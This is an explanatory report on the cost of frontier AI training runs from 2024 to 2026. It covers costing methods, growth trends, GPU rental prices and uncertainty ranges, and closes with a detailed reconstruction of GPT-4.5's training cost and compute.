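# What frontier AI training runs cost from 2024 to 2026, and whether the growth trend held

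## What counts as the cost of a training run, and the trend up to 2024

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude consist of billions of numbers, called weights, whose values are set during training. The model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and the training software measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This process repeats over trillions of words. Training the largest models occupies tens of thousands of specialized chips for months, and Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the cost of the most advanced ones at hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute whose databases are the main public record of these costs. How fast the costs grow affects who can afford to build such models and how long developers can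 keep getting better models by spending more.

A run has two stages. In pretraining, described above and usually the longer stage, the model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data. Post-training is all the training after that. Developers give the model examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts it according to how the attempts score. Post-training turns a predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions or, more recently, one that works through a hard problem step by step. The final run produces the released version and includes post-training, but not the trial runs that come before it.

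The size of a training run can be measured in FLOP or GPU-hours. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or multiplication. The total number of FLOP in a run is its training compute. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A GPU-hour is one accelerator chip used for one hour. (GPU stands for graphics processing unit, the kind of chip from which many AI chips were developed.) A chip's speed is its FLOP per second (FLOP/s), so a faster chip performs more FLOP in each GPU-hour. Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, so multiplying a run's GPU-hours by the market price per GPU-hour gives its rental cost.

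Developers rarely say what a run cost. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. A cost figure would let rivals estimate some of the same facts. Even if developers were more open, those that own their chips would still have to decide what share of the purchase price to charge to each run, because they aren't billed for runs individually.

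Outsiders therefore make estimates from whatever is public about the chips, the length of the run or the model itself, and the margins of error are wide. Epoch AI grades the records in its database by reliability. Even a "confident" grade means only that the training compute figure is within a factor of three of the true value, in either direction, and for "speculative" records the factor is 30.

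### Four different costs

The cost a news story gives for a model may refer to any of four quantities, which can differ twentyfold for the same model. GPT-4 is a good example because outsiders have estimated three of the four.

The smallest figure is the cost of the final run. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates it at $40 million for GPT-4. This is the cost of electricity plus the amortized cost of the hardware, meaning the share of its purchase price that corresponds to the part of its useful life the run took up.

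The full cost of developing the model is larger because it also includes experiments, failed attempts, evaluations and staff pay. The extra computing raises GPT-4's hardware cost from $40 million to $90 million. Across the four models that Cottier and colleagues examined in this way, pay including equity made up 29 to 49 percent of the total. They count fine-tuning, a form of post-training, as part of development rather than the final run, which matters for later comparisons. This probably made little difference in 2023, when post-training was cheap compared with pretraining.

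The same paper estimates that the chips, servers and networking OpenAI used to train GPT-4 cost about $800 million to acquire, or 20 times the amortized cost of the run. The amortized figure is much lower because the run used only a small part of the hardware's working life, leaving the rest for other work. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a rough idea of how long that life is. For leading chips since Nvidia's V100, the median time between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years.

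The remaining quantity is a company's yearly computing bill, which covers all the chip time it pays for, whatever the purpose. Epoch AI's breakdown of spending at three AI companies separates R&D compute, which is used to develop models, from the rest, much of which goes on answering customers' requests. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute spending for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Neither figure gives the cost of a single training run, and a company's bill can quadruple in a year because it has four times as many customers.

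The distinction that causes the most trouble in counting training costs is between buying a data center and using it for a while. A campus of 100,000 H100s, the flagship AI chip Nvidia released in 2022, costs about $5 billion to build. At the 2024 price of $28,000 that Epoch AI uses for the H100, the chips alone come to $2.8 billion. The rest goes to servers, networking and buildings, which Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* notes are not included in chip prices.

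Three months of the campus's time, on the other hand, costs about $500 million. Running 100,000 chips for three months uses roughly 219 million GPU-hours, and $500 million corresponds to a price of just under $2.30 for each. An owner's books would give a similar answer. On the depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues use, hardware loses about 28 percent of its value in a year, which makes the loss over three months roughly $400 million on a $5 billion campus, before electricity. (Buildings last longer than chips, so this is on the high side.)

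Calling a run on this campus a "$5 billion training run" therefore overstates its cost by a factor of ten. Amortized or rental cost is a better measure of what a given model cost to make. The purchase price is more useful for judging who can enter the field, because a developer that needs 100,000 chips in one place for three months may find nobody willing to rent them out on those terms, and would then have to raise the money for the whole campus.

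### The trend to be tested

The usual baseline for the growth of final-run costs comes from the first version of the same study, summarized in June 2024 in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). The study estimated the cost of 45 frontier models, defined as models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. The amortized hardware and energy cost of the final run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.0 to 3.1. The study projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if that growth continued.

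The growth rate changes little with the method used. The current version of the paper covers 41 models instead of 45, and the rate is still 2.4 times a year. Pricing the same kind of runs at cloud rental rates gives 2.5 times a year, as does using the up-front cost of acquiring the hardware. The only choice that changes the result noticeably is whether to include models trained on TPUs, Google's own chips. Google had never sold TPUs, so their cost is an estimate. Without those models, growth rises to about 3 times a year.

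The dollar estimates are much less certain than the growth rate. Costs based on rental prices are on average about twice as high as amortized costs. Cottier and colleagues prefer the amortized figures because large developers own their hardware or have private deals below the list price. The choice affects their projection, which starts from $40 million for GPT-4 in March 2023, grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, and passes $1 billion in late 2026. Starting from $80 million, costs would pass $1 billion about nine months sooner at the same growth rate.

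Some people in the industry expected a billion-dollar run sooner. Cottier and colleagues cite Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single run that year.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* page, updated on 5 November 2026, gives a faster rate, with training costs growing by 3.5 times a year and the training compute of frontier language models by 5 times a year since 2020. The 3.5 is probably higher than the 2.4 mostly because its period starts later. *Trends in AI* does not give a method for its cost figure, but *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, attributes both rates to Epoch AI as amortized hardware and energy costs, with the 3.5 measured since 2020 and the 2.4 since 2016. The sample may also contribute, because the 5-times compute figure covers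 the top five language models, whereas the 2.4 covers the top ten models of every kind.

The growth rates for cost and compute are consistent with each other. Compute grows faster than cost because a dollar buys more computation each year. Epoch AI finds that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 percent a year since 2023. Multiplying cost growth of 3.5 times a year by 1.49 gives compute growth of about 5.2 times a year. So where a run's compute is known but its cost is not, growth in compute can serve as a check on growth in cost, though a rough one because Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for the compute trend is 4 to 6 times a year.

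The gap between growth rates of 2.4 and 3.5 times a year compounds into a large difference in cost. The table below starts both rates from GPT-4 at $40 million in March 2023. The 2.4 column follows the method of Cottier and colleagues, while the 3.5 column applies Epoch AI's newer rate to their starting point for comparison.

| Date | Most expensive run, growing 2.4 times a year | Most expensive run, growing 3.5 times a year |
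|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $190 million | $380 million |
| Start of 2026 | $460 million | $1.3 billion |
| Start of 2027 | $1.1 billion | $4.7 billion |

A run that costs $1.5 billion at the end of 2026 would thus be ahead of one trend and far behind the other.

### What acceleration, continuation and slowdown would look like

The best measure of the trend is the cost of the record run, the most expensive final run that anyone has publicly estimated up to a given date. The estimates need to use the same costing method, because comparing an amortized cost for 2023 with a rental cost for 2026 would by itself roughly double the apparent increase, equivalent to nine months of growth at the older rate.

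If growth were accelerating, successive record costs would rise further and further above the 3.5 column, from well over $380 million by the start of 2025 to a multiple of $1.3 billion a year later. One expensive run would not establish this, because even Epoch AI's most reliable compute estimates have a margin of error of a factor of three. That is more than a year's growth at 2.4 times a year, so a single point above the line could easily be an error in the estimate.

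If the trend continued, the record cost would double every nine months at the older rate, or every six to seven months at the newer one, and the estimates would scatter, perhaps widely, around the figures in the corresponding column. In Cottier and colleagues' data, the fitted trend explains only 58 percent of the variation in the logarithm of cost, so individual models were often well off the line even while the trend held.

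If growth slowed, new records would fall below the 2.4 column, or one record would stand for a long time. After one year without a new record, a run that started exactly on the 2.4 trend would be at about 42 percent of the trend value. One possible cause of a slowdown is a limit on the length of runs, which Epoch AI finds has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends frontier runs will reach that limit around 2027. After that, developers could keep up the pace only by adding chips faster.

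Pretraining could also slow down alone. Its cost would then level off from one generation of models to the next, but rising spending on reinforcement learning could keep the total for the final run on trend, so the two stages need separate estimates wherever the evidence allows. A record can also stand because developers no longer release enough information for anyone to estimate the cost of later runs. In 2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run. If costs had stopped growing, developers' training clusters and their spending on R&D compute should have levelled off too. If those kept growing quickly, the lack of new records more likely reflects a gap in the public evidence.

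## How to estimate the cost of a run from public evidence

An outsider can estimate a run's cost by multiplying its GPU-hours by the price per GPU-hour. There are two ways to get the GPU-hours, depending on what is public about the run.

Route A starts from the hardware:

Cost = chips × hours × price per GPU-hour

Suppose a hypothetical training run uses 50,000 H100s for 78 days. Each chip runs for 1,872 hours, for a total of 93.6 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run costs about $187 million.

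Route B starts from the training compute:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The peak is the chip's theoretical top speed, utilization is the share of that speed that goes into useful training arithmetic, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Suppose the invented run took 10^26 FLOP. An H100 has a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 30 percent utilization it performs about 1.07 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour. The run would therefore need about 94 million GPU-hours, which at $2 each again comes to about $187 million.

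Epoch AI used both routes to estimate the cost of OpenAI's models from 2024 and early 2025. It used Route A for GPT-4.5, because it had better evidence on the cluster and the length of the run than on the FLOP count, and Route B for most of the others, including GPT-4o.

### Where the FLOP figure comes from

The most reliable way to estimate FLOP is to count the operations. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter (another name for a weight), or 2 FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about 4 more. Training compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × training tokens.

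The AI company Reflection released its first model, Beam, in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The formula uses active parameters because Beam is a mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only some of the model's parameters. Using all 501 billion parameters would overstate the compute by a factor of about 21.

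The rule of six leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to earlier ones. For a model with 8 billion parameters that processes 8,192 tokens at a time, *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) counts 57.9 billion FLOP per token, while the rule gives 48.2 billion. This error is small compared with the others in a cost estimate.

Developers of the largest closed models don't publish parameter counts, so outsiders often estimate compute from hardware and training time. They multiply the number of chips by the seconds of training, the peak speed of each chip and an assumed utilization. *Estimation*, the documentation for Epoch AI's database, applies this method to a 2020 OpenAI image model that took about 2,500 V100 chip-days to train. At an assumed 30 percent utilization, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can,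 because a hardware estimate usually requires guessing the utilization.

If neither the model nor the hardware is known, benchmark scores can give a rough estimate of training compute. For each of many benchmarks, Epoch AI fits a curve of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the unknown model's score. This assumes that the unknown model was trained about as efficiently as the others. If its developer used a more efficient training method, the model would score higher for the same compute and the estimate would be too high. Epoch AI tries to limit this problem by comparing models of similar efficiency.

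Epoch AI grades the reliability of each estimate in its database by how much guesswork it involves. An estimate can still be "confident" if it assumes only the utilization. Not knowing the number format can lower the grade to "likely", which means the estimate should be within a factor of ten of the true value. The GPT-4 estimate is "speculative" because both the hardware and the training time come from secondhand reports.

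Route B adds no information when the FLOP figure was calculated from chip count and training time. Multiplying by an assumed utilization and then dividing by the same number returns the original GPU-hours. Using different utilizations in the two steps introduces an error. For example, calculating FLOP at 40 percent utilization and converting back at 30 percent overstates the GPU-hours by a third.

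### Rental cost and amortized cost

The $187 million above is a rental cost. If the developer owns its chips, the amortized cost is closer to what the run costs the developer.

Cottier and colleagues calculate amortized cost from the value that the hardware loses during the run. In the invented run, an H100 costs $28,000. A cost breakdown of Nvidia's H100 server that they cite implies a factor of about 1.4 for the rest of the server, and they add 23 percent for networking, for a total of about $48,000 per chip. If the run starts a year after the hardware became available, each chip with its share of equipment is worth about $34,800. It then loses value at a rate of 32 percent a year, or $1.28 per hour. (The loss over a full year is 28 percent, because the rate applies to a shrinking value.) Over 93.6 million GPU-hours, the loss comes to $120 million.

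Electricity adds little to the total cost. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. If servers average 75 percent of their maximum draw, and cooling and power distribution add 10 percent, each GPU-hour uses just over one kilowatt-hour. At 8.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, the average industrial price in Epoch AI's model of data center costs, electricity for the run costs $8 million, which brings the amortized cost to $128 million.

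This method leaves out buildings, staff and the cost of the money tied up in the hardware. Epoch AI's data center model includes them. An earlier version, for H100s, estimated the yearly cost of ownership at $10.8 million per megawatt of computing equipment, or about $1.57 per GPU-hour.

| Method | Cost per GPU-hour | Cost of the invented run |
|---|---|---|
| Rental | $2.00 | $187 million |
| Full cost of ownership | $1.57 | $147 million |
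| Lost hardware value plus electricity | $1.37 | $128 million |

The ownership figures depend heavily on how long the hardware stays useful. The simplest formula, from Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), divides the training time by the hardware's life and multiplies by the purchase price. The invented run uses $2.4 billion of hardware for 78 days. Its ownership cost before electricity is $256 million if the hardware lasts two years (the 2023 study's assumption), $128 million if it lasts four, and $85 million if it lasts six.

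Rental and amortized costs in the table differ by less than 50 percent, whereas in Cottier and colleagues' data, which ended in 2023, rental cost averaged twice the amortized cost. For Grok 4, Epoch AI got $490 million by both methods. The ratio depends on the rental market, so halving a recent rental estimate is not a reliable way to get an amortized one.

Such estimates can rarely be checked against real bills. Cottier and colleagues found two cases where they could be, both for models far smaller than GPT-4. Meta's training log for OPT-175B implies a cost of $2.0 million, while Cottier and colleagues estimated $1.5 million for rental and $0.7 million amortized. For BLOOM, an open model from a research collaboration, they infer a true cost of about $1.2 million, between their amortized estimate of $0.8 million and their rental estimate of $2.0 million. These checks mostly test the prices,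 because the computing resources behind both models were public. For a closed model, the GPU-hours are uncertain as well.

### Utilization, number format and chip generation

Of the inputs to Route B, utilization is the hardest for an outsider to know. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines it as tokens per second times the FLOP per token, divided by the chip's peak speed. This differs from the "GPU utilization" that monitoring software displays, which can stay high while a chip waits for data from memory.

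Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent as the typical utilization for large runs. The invented run would cost $187 million at 30 percent and $112 million at 50 percent. Some recent developers report much lower utilization. Beam's was 21 percent in steady running and 18 percent on average. The average is the figure to use for cost, because developers have to pay for chips even when a run stalls. At 18 percent, the invented run would cost $312 million. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on a smaller model, reports averages of 21 percent for one phase of training and 8 percent for another.

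Trinity Large, a model from the small American company Arcee AI, shows how far off the standard assumption of 30 percent utilization can be. The model's description page, *Trinity-Large-Preview*, lists 17 trillion training tokens and 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips. The newsletter Interconnects gives 13 billion active parameters, and notes by Glenn Lockwood put pretraining at 33 days. Route A therefore gives 1.6 million GPU-hours. For Route B, the parameter and token counts imply 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take only 0.55 million GPU-hours at 30 percent utilization. The two estimates agree only if utilization averaged about 10 percent of the chips' 16-bit peak. Large developers with more experience probably achieve higher utilization, but outsiders can't confirm it.

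Number format affects cost because chips calculate faster when each number takes up fewer bits. An H100's rated speed is twice as high in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit. If the invented run used 8-bit arithmetic at the same 30 percent utilization, its cost would halve to $94 million. Real gains are smaller because parts of training stay in the older format. *Quartet II* (2026) tested 4-bit training on a single chip and measured speedups of 1.48 to 1.68 times over 16-bit for models of 3 to 11 billion parameters, less than even the twofold rated speedup for 8-bit.

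The peak and the utilization must refer to the same number format. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* measures 4-bit training against the 16-bit peak, so utilization can exceed 100 percent. Manufacturers also advertise peaks for "sparse" arithmetic, in which the chip skips some of the numbers. These are twice the "dense" peaks that apply to ordinary training, so using a sparse peak by mistake halves the estimated cost.

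Blackwell, the Nvidia chip generation after the H100's, has a dense 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, two and a half times that of the H100. At 30 percent utilization, the invented run would need 37 million GPU-hours on Blackwell instead of 94 million. Blackwell therefore saves money only if its hourly rent is less than about two and a half times the H100's, or if the developer gets higher utilization from it. Hardware also improves in jumps. Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell took over most new spending.

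### Rental prices from 2024 to 2026

H100 rental prices fell for most of 2024 and 2025 and then rose sharply. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that surveys buyers and sellers of computing, reports that the price on one-year contracts rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Demand for running AI models outgrew the supply of both H100s and Blackwell chips, although many observers had expected the H100 to get cheaper as Blackwell arrived.

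Most computing is sold under privately negotiated contracts of six months or more. Cloud companies' posted prices are usually higher and often change only after contract prices have moved. In the first quarter of 2024, one-year H100 contracts cost $2.50 to $3.10 per GPU-hour, while the broader index in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, which gives the large clouds more weight, stood at $5.78.

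Prices for Blackwell's B200 are even less settled. In April 2026, SemiAnalysis' index put the price at $3.68, while the investor Tomasz Tunguz cited a spot price of $4.95 from the data company Ornn, up from $2.31 six weeks earlier. Later figures are higher, both those from the data company Silicon Data, which the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Какая амортизация GPU* (2026), and the median posted prices across cloud companies that Sarı (2026) calculated in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*.

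| Date | Kind of price | H100 | B200 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | One-year contract | $2.50–3.10 | | SemiAnalysis |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | One-year contract | $1.90–2.10 | | SemiAnalysis |
| October 2025 | One-year contract | $1.45–1.95 | | SemiAnalysis |
| April 2026 | One-year contract | $2.10–2.70 | | SemiAnalysis |
| April 2026 | Composite index | | $3.68 | SemiAnalysis |
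| April 2026 | Spot | | $4.95 | Tunguz |
| August 2026 | Market rate | Nearly $3 | $5.50–5.80 | *Какая амортизация GPU* |
| November 2026 | Posted, on demand | $3.92 | $7.99 | Sarı |

The rows use different kinds of price, so the rise from April to November 2026 partly reflects a switch from contracts to posted rates. But prices also rose within single series. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported Ornn data showing H100 rents up 35 percent and B200 rents up 120 percent since January. The cloud company Nebius raised its posted H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

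The invented run costs $159 million at $1.70 an hour and $220 million at $2.35 for the same computation. Both rates may be wrong for a large developer. SemiAnalysis finds that AI labs dominate the market for contracts of four to five years, so a lab that trained a model in 2026 may have been paying a price set in 2024 or 2025. Cottier and colleagues account for this by using the price of a three-year commitment from about the time the developer would have obtained the hardware. Pricing 2026 runs at the rates posted in late 2026 would make an acceleration in rental prices look like an acceleration in training costs.

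### Combining the ranges

Several inputs are uncertain, so a single figure such as $187 million looks more precise than it is. Multiplying all the lowest values together, and then all the highest, gives a range that is too wide, because the inputs are unlikely to all be at their lowest or all at their highest.

The usual solution is Monte Carlo sampling. A computer draws a value for each input at random from its plausible range, calculates the cost, and repeats this thousands of times. The median of the resulting costs is the central estimate, and their spread shows the uncertainty.

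*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) does this with 50,000 draws for models from two Chinese companies. It assumes an 80 percent chance that pretraining utilization is between 15 and 35 percent, and the same chance that the hourly price is between $1.50 and $3.00. (It uses a lower range of utilization for reinforcement learning.) For the invented run, these assumptions give a median of $260 million and an 80 percent range of about $150 million to $450 million. Pairing the highest utilization with the lowest price, and the lowest utilization with the highest price, would have given a range of $120 million to $560 million.

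That calculation does not include uncertainty in the 10^26 FLOP figure. Adding the factor-of-three uncertainty in compute that comes with Epoch AI's "confident" grade widens the 90 percent range to roughly $70 million to $960 million. So for most closed models, better evidence on compute would narrow the cost estimate more than better evidence on prices.

The uncertainty in a total for several models depends on how far their estimates share the same errors. Suppose a company trained ten models, each the size of the invented run. If the computer draws a separate price and utilization for each model, high draws for some offset low draws for others, and the 80 percent range for the total narrows to about $2.3 billion to $3.4 billion. But if the assumed price is too high for one model, it is probably too high for the other nine. Denain and Wu therefore draw one price and one utilization in each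 round and apply them to every model. Doing that here gives a range of $1.5 billion to $4.5 billion. The right range is probably between these two in width, because utilization does differ from model to model, as Beam and Trinity Large show.

If the cost estimates for two runs use the same mistaken price, the error cancels out of the ratio between them. This is one reason the growth rate of costs is better known than their level, although the errors don't cancel when the runs used different chips or took place in different markets.

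### Common mistakes

Some errors are larger than any of these ranges. For example, counting the full cost of the data center toward the hypothetical run would raise its estimate from $128 million to more than $2.4 billion.

A company's training budget is also easy to mistake for the cost of one model. According to Lockwood, Arcee AI's $20 million covered four models over six months, including salaries, data and storage, but VentureBeat reported that the company committed that amount to a single 33-day run for Trinity Large. At $5 per GPU-hour, that run would account for about $8 million of the total. Similarly, the $3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on training compute in 2024 was not the cost of any one model.

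When a company releases both a base model and a version with further training, the two share one pretraining run. Adding the full cost of each release would count that run twice, so Denain and Wu count it once.

Adjusting for inflation also matters, though less. Epoch AI's database gives training costs in 2023 dollars, as Poleg notes in a chart based on it, while rental prices are in the dollars of the year they were quoted. At 3 percent annual inflation, a cost is about 9 percent higher in 2026 dollars than in 2023 dollars.

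## GPT-4.5: an estimate from cluster size and duration

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025, nearly two years after GPT-4, and called it its largest model yet. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the last model OpenAI planned to build with the pretraining method used for its earlier ones. Unlike reasoning models, GPT-4.5 doesn't work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI (2025) described post-training methods similar to those for GPT-4o in the model's system card. Pretraining therefore accounts for almost all of GPT-4.5's training cost.

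The launch post, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025), mentions training on Microsoft's Azure supercomputers and calls the model "very large and compute-intensive". It gives no chip count, training time, FLOP figure or cost. Glenn Lockwood's notes, *GPT 4.5*, excerpt a later conversation in which OpenAI staff discussed the run. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that no single cluster had enough computing power, so the company had to train across several. OpenAI was aiming for another tenfold jump. It also did several large trial runs before the final one.

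OpenAI's prices for developers also suggested that the model was large. Simon Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (2025) lists $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times the prices for GPT-4o. But prices are a poor guide to training cost because they include a profit margin and the expense of keeping chips ready for a model that few people may use.

OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 to developers for only four and a half months, about as long as the model's training run probably took. OpenAI (2025) announced the 14 July cutoff in April 2025, when it launched the cheaper GPT-4.1. ChatGPT subscribers kept GPT-4.5 until 26 June 2026, according to OpenAI's help pages. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

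### Rebuilding the estimate

Epoch AI estimated the cost by Route A, using the number of chips, the length of the run and the price per GPU-hour. It gave each input a range, with a 10 percent chance that the true value is below the range and a 10 percent chance that it is above.

| | H100s | Days | GPU-hours | Price per GPU-hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs low | 40,000 | 90 | 86 million | $1.50 | $130 million |
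| Geometric midpoints | 63,000 | 122 | 185 million | $2.12 | $390 million |
| All inputs high | 100,000 | 165 | 396 million | $3.00 | $1.19 billion |

A geometric midpoint is the square root of the product of the low and high values. It suits inputs that are equally likely to be too low or too high by a given factor. The result, $390 million, is close to Epoch AI's published figure of about $400 million.

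The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of nine, but neither is likely. If the three inputs are independent, there is a one in a thousand chance that all of them fall below their low values. Combining the inputs as lognormal distributions (bell curves on a scale of ratios) gives an 80 percent range of about $205 million to $750 million. Cluster size accounts for about half of the uncertainty, and price and duration account for the rest.

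The $390 million estimate is a rental cost, which is appropriate for OpenAI because it owned very little AI hardware in 2024 and rented from cloud companies. But the $40 million estimate for GPT-4 is an amortized cost, so it is better to compare it with an amortized cost for GPT-4.5. At the $1.37 per GPU-hour calculated earlier for lost hardware value and electricity, GPT-4.5's 185 million GPU-hours come to about $250 million. The increase from GPT-4 was therefore closer to a factor of six than the factor of ten implied by the rental cost.

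### Where the inputs come from

The price is the easiest input to estimate. Epoch AI's range includes a general market rate of about $2 per H100-hour and most of the one-year contract prices in SemiAnalysis' survey for 2024. Microsoft's price to OpenAI is not public.

Epoch AI judges that the run probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2024 that OpenAI said it had only recently started training its next tier of model, which fits a start in late spring. Mid-May to mid-September is 123 days, almost exactly the midpoint in the table. The first of May to the end of September is 153 days, so the high value of 165 allows for a slightly late finish. Some delay is plausible, because in the conversation that Lockwood excerpts, OpenAI staff recalled that their status tracker had at one point projected a finish about two years away, before they fixed several problems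 and the run sped up.

The number of chips is the hardest input to establish, partly because OpenAI has never said which data centers it used. Epoch AI assumes that the run took place at Microsoft's campus in Goodyear, Arizona. This is reasonable because *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) identified an Arizona site as Microsoft's largest training cluster in September 2024. Epoch AI based its range of 40,000 to 100,000 chips on its own analysis of satellite images of the campus and an outside estimate.

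Satellite images show when a building goes up and how much cooling equipment stands around it. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment indicates how much power the building can supply to its computers. Dividing that power by the power each chip needs gives the number of chips it can run. Epoch AI puts the first building at Goodyear at 40 megawatts, which is enough for 29,000 H100s at about 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server.

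More recent analysis of the images makes the original range look high. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Goodyear*, updated in July 2026, has only this first building operating during the summer of 2024:

| Buildings operating | From | Capacity in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2023 | 29,000 |
| 1 and 2 | January 2025 | 58,000 |
| 1 to 4 | September 2025 | 205,000 |

On this timeline, the campus had fewer chips during the run than Epoch AI's low value of 40,000. With 29,000 chips and the other inputs at their midpoints, the run would have cost about $180 million. Ontiveros, Patel and Xie (2025), in *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed*, date the second building to 2024 rather than January 2025. They say it held H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory and the same arithmetic speed. If that building was ready for the whole run, 58,000 chips would bring the cost to about $360 million.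 Epoch AI dates the openings by interpolating between images, so its dates could be off by some months, but the second building would have had to open at least eight months earlier than Epoch AI estimates to be ready for the whole run.

Tootoonchian's remark about training across several clusters offers a better explanation. If one cluster was not enough, OpenAI could have added chips from other Microsoft sites, so the number at Goodyear would not limit the size of the run. He did not say how many clusters there were or whether they were on the same campus. The total could still be near 63,000, but the satellite images no longer provide much support for that number, and the upper end of the range depends on chips that no outsider has located.

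### The dispute over compute

Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute differ by a factor of nearly eight. The lowest, 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, comes from Epoch AI's 2025 list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI inferred the figure from benchmark scores and labeled it "low-precision". When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.0.

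The figure of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP is only three times the compute of GPT-4, and it is hard to reconcile with the hardware. At 35 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, that much compute would take about 51 million GPU-hours and cost about $110 million, which is less than the cost estimated here with every input at its low value. Epoch AI doesn't seem to rely on the figure. In its note on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 in the same list, it groups GPT-4.5 with Grok 3 as a "next-generation" model, and it lists Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

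The benchmark method probably gives a low answer here because of the models it uses for comparison. The largest one in Epoch AI's published accuracy test was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so any estimate for GPT-4.5 requires extending the curve beyond the known cases. Epoch AI also limited the comparison to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* used eight Llama 3 models alone and found that GPT-4.5 scored at or above the level their trend predicts for 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Scores that suggest 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP against one set of models are thus compatible with four times as much against another. (The essay doesn't derive the 2.5 × 10^26 from the scores. It assumes ten times GPT-4's compute and checks whether the scores fit.)

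At 35 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, 185 million GPU-hours yield 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, about 11 times GPT-4's compute. This is close to the tenfold increase OpenAI was aiming for, but that target doesn't confirm how much compute OpenAI actually used.

Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* also suggests a tenfold increase in compute, from five times the parameters and twice the data, but warns that no released numbers support this. It guesses that the model has 5 to 7 trillion parameters in total and about 600 billion active ones. The active-parameter guess implies a smaller increase. If GPT-4.5 trained on twice the 13 trillion tokens reported for GPT-4, 600 billion active parameters would imply only about 9 × 10^25 FLOP, or four to five times GPT-4's compute.

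The highest estimate, 5 × 10^26 FLOP, comes from a forum commenter who assumed 100,000 H100s and 8-bit arithmetic. *Hidden messages from OpenAI GPT 4.5 announcement* points out that OpenAI's launch video mentioned training at low precision, which gives the 8-bit assumption some support. But "low precision" could also mean that only some of the calculations used fewer bits.

| Basis of the estimate | FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 | Share of 16-bit peak needed over 185 million GPU-hours |
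|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores | 6.4 × 10^25 | 3 | 10% |
| Cluster and duration, 16-bit | 2.3 × 10^26 | 11 | 35% |
| Ten times GPT-4, in *Pre-training isn't dead* | 2.5 × 10^26 | 12 | 38% |
| 100,000 H100s, 8-bit | 5 × 10^26 | 24 | 76% |

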